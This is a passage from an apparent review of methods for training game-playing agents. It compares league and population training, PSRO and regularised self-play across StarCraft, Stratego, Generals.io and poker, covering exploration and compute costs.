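Exact exploitability can be computed only for games that a computer can go through completely. Exploration is also fairly easy in such games. A game of Tic-Tac-Toe lasts a few moves, so random play soon reaches most of what can happen. Exploration is harder in StarCraft, as the example of air units showed. If a plan needs 20 particular choices and regularisation keeps the probability of each at 5%, the complete plan would appear by chance about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Randomness prevents an agent from abandoning individual actions, but it doesn't make the agent discover long plans.

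Human data and exploiters are meant to help an agent find strong plans that look bad until they are complete, and AlphaStar and ROA-Star both relied on openings from human games. The Generals.io agent also needed help reaching a first win, because a random player hardly ever finds the enemy base. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart and gradually moved them to the normal distance of at least 17. This hand-made sequence solved the first-win problem, but it would not necessarily reveal a strong plan that looks bad at first.

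The small games also give some conflicting evidence. Bighashdel and colleagues found that PSRO-style methods consistently did better than agents that learn independently, in both card games and simulated environments. Rudolph and colleagues would probably question how carefully the independent learners were tuned, as they did with earlier comparisons.

### What each approach costs

The published figures describe different hardware and games, so they give only a rough comparison:

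| System | Method | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | League of 12 agents | 256 TPU cores and 4,100 CPU cores per agent | 44 days |
| DeepNash | One agent, regularised self-play | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2 to 3 months |
| Ataraxos | One agent, regularised self-play | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 for the guessing network | 7 days, then 4 |
| Generals.io agent | One agent, plain self-play | 4 GPUs | 7 days |

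Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices and that Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on the recollection of one of its developers. Both programs train a single agent, so populations don't explain why their costs differ by a factor of several hundred. Ataraxos used about a thirtieth as many games, much faster simulation, and a better training recipe. Comparing Ataraxos's cost with AlphaStar's would therefore be a poor way to estimate what a league costs.

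Leagues can also become more efficient. Huang and colleagues say that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but their per-agent figures show a smaller gap. Each ROA-Star agent trained on 11,000 steps per second, about 4.5 times fewer than AlphaStar's 50,000. It used 64 V100 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores, which is slightly more cores than an AlphaStar agent used.

For PSRO, the clearest figures come from small games. In Bighashdel and colleagues' Leduc hold'em experiment, standard PSRO used about two million training games over 100 rounds. Leduc has only a six-card deck, yet Ataraxos learned full Stratego with only about 80 times as many games, 163 million. But the poker experiment measured how close the mixture came to an exact equilibrium, whereas Ataraxos only had to beat strong opponents.

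A finished population can also take a lot of compute to use. A program that searches during the game needs the mixture's move probabilities in the current position, so with 50 policies it would have to run 50 networks over the whole game so far. Training one network to imitate the mixture, as in neural fictitious self-play, avoids this but adds errors. Perolat and colleagues note that representing an optimal policy as a mixture may take a number of policies that grows exponentially with the size of the game. AlphaStar avoids running a whole population by using only its main agent.

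### Where the evidence favours each approach

Hidden information alone is no longer a good reason to build a population. It requires an agent to randomise and causes plain self-play to cycle, but regularised self-play has handled both problems in exact tests on small games and in long series against Stratego champions. PSRO is easier to justify in games small enough for accurate best responses. In those games, the test it uses to decide when to stop also measures how far its mixture is from equilibrium.

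The kind of cycle a game has matters more than whether it has one. Regularisation works well when the cycle runs through options the agent already knows, such as bluffing more or less often. In StarCraft, many cycles involve specialised plans that an agent has to discover before it can defend against them. There is better evidence for leagues in that setting, since adding exploiters to AlphaStar's main agents improved both their ratings and the variety of the league. But adding exploiters also meant training more agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the main agents would have gained from the extra computation.

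Difficult exploration is the strongest reason to use human data, but a weaker reason to use exploiters. An exploiter faces the same search problem as the main agent unless it has a better starting point, a target to aim for, or a long search of its own, as the ring attacker in Go had.

With a small budget, a well-tuned single agent is the better choice, since the exploiters in Han and colleagues' smaller StarCraft league could hardly keep up with the agents they were meant to beat. With a larger budget, Czempin and Gleave argue that training opponents against the agent becomes worthwhile once self-play has converged. This is especially true if an attacker will be able to train against the finished agent.
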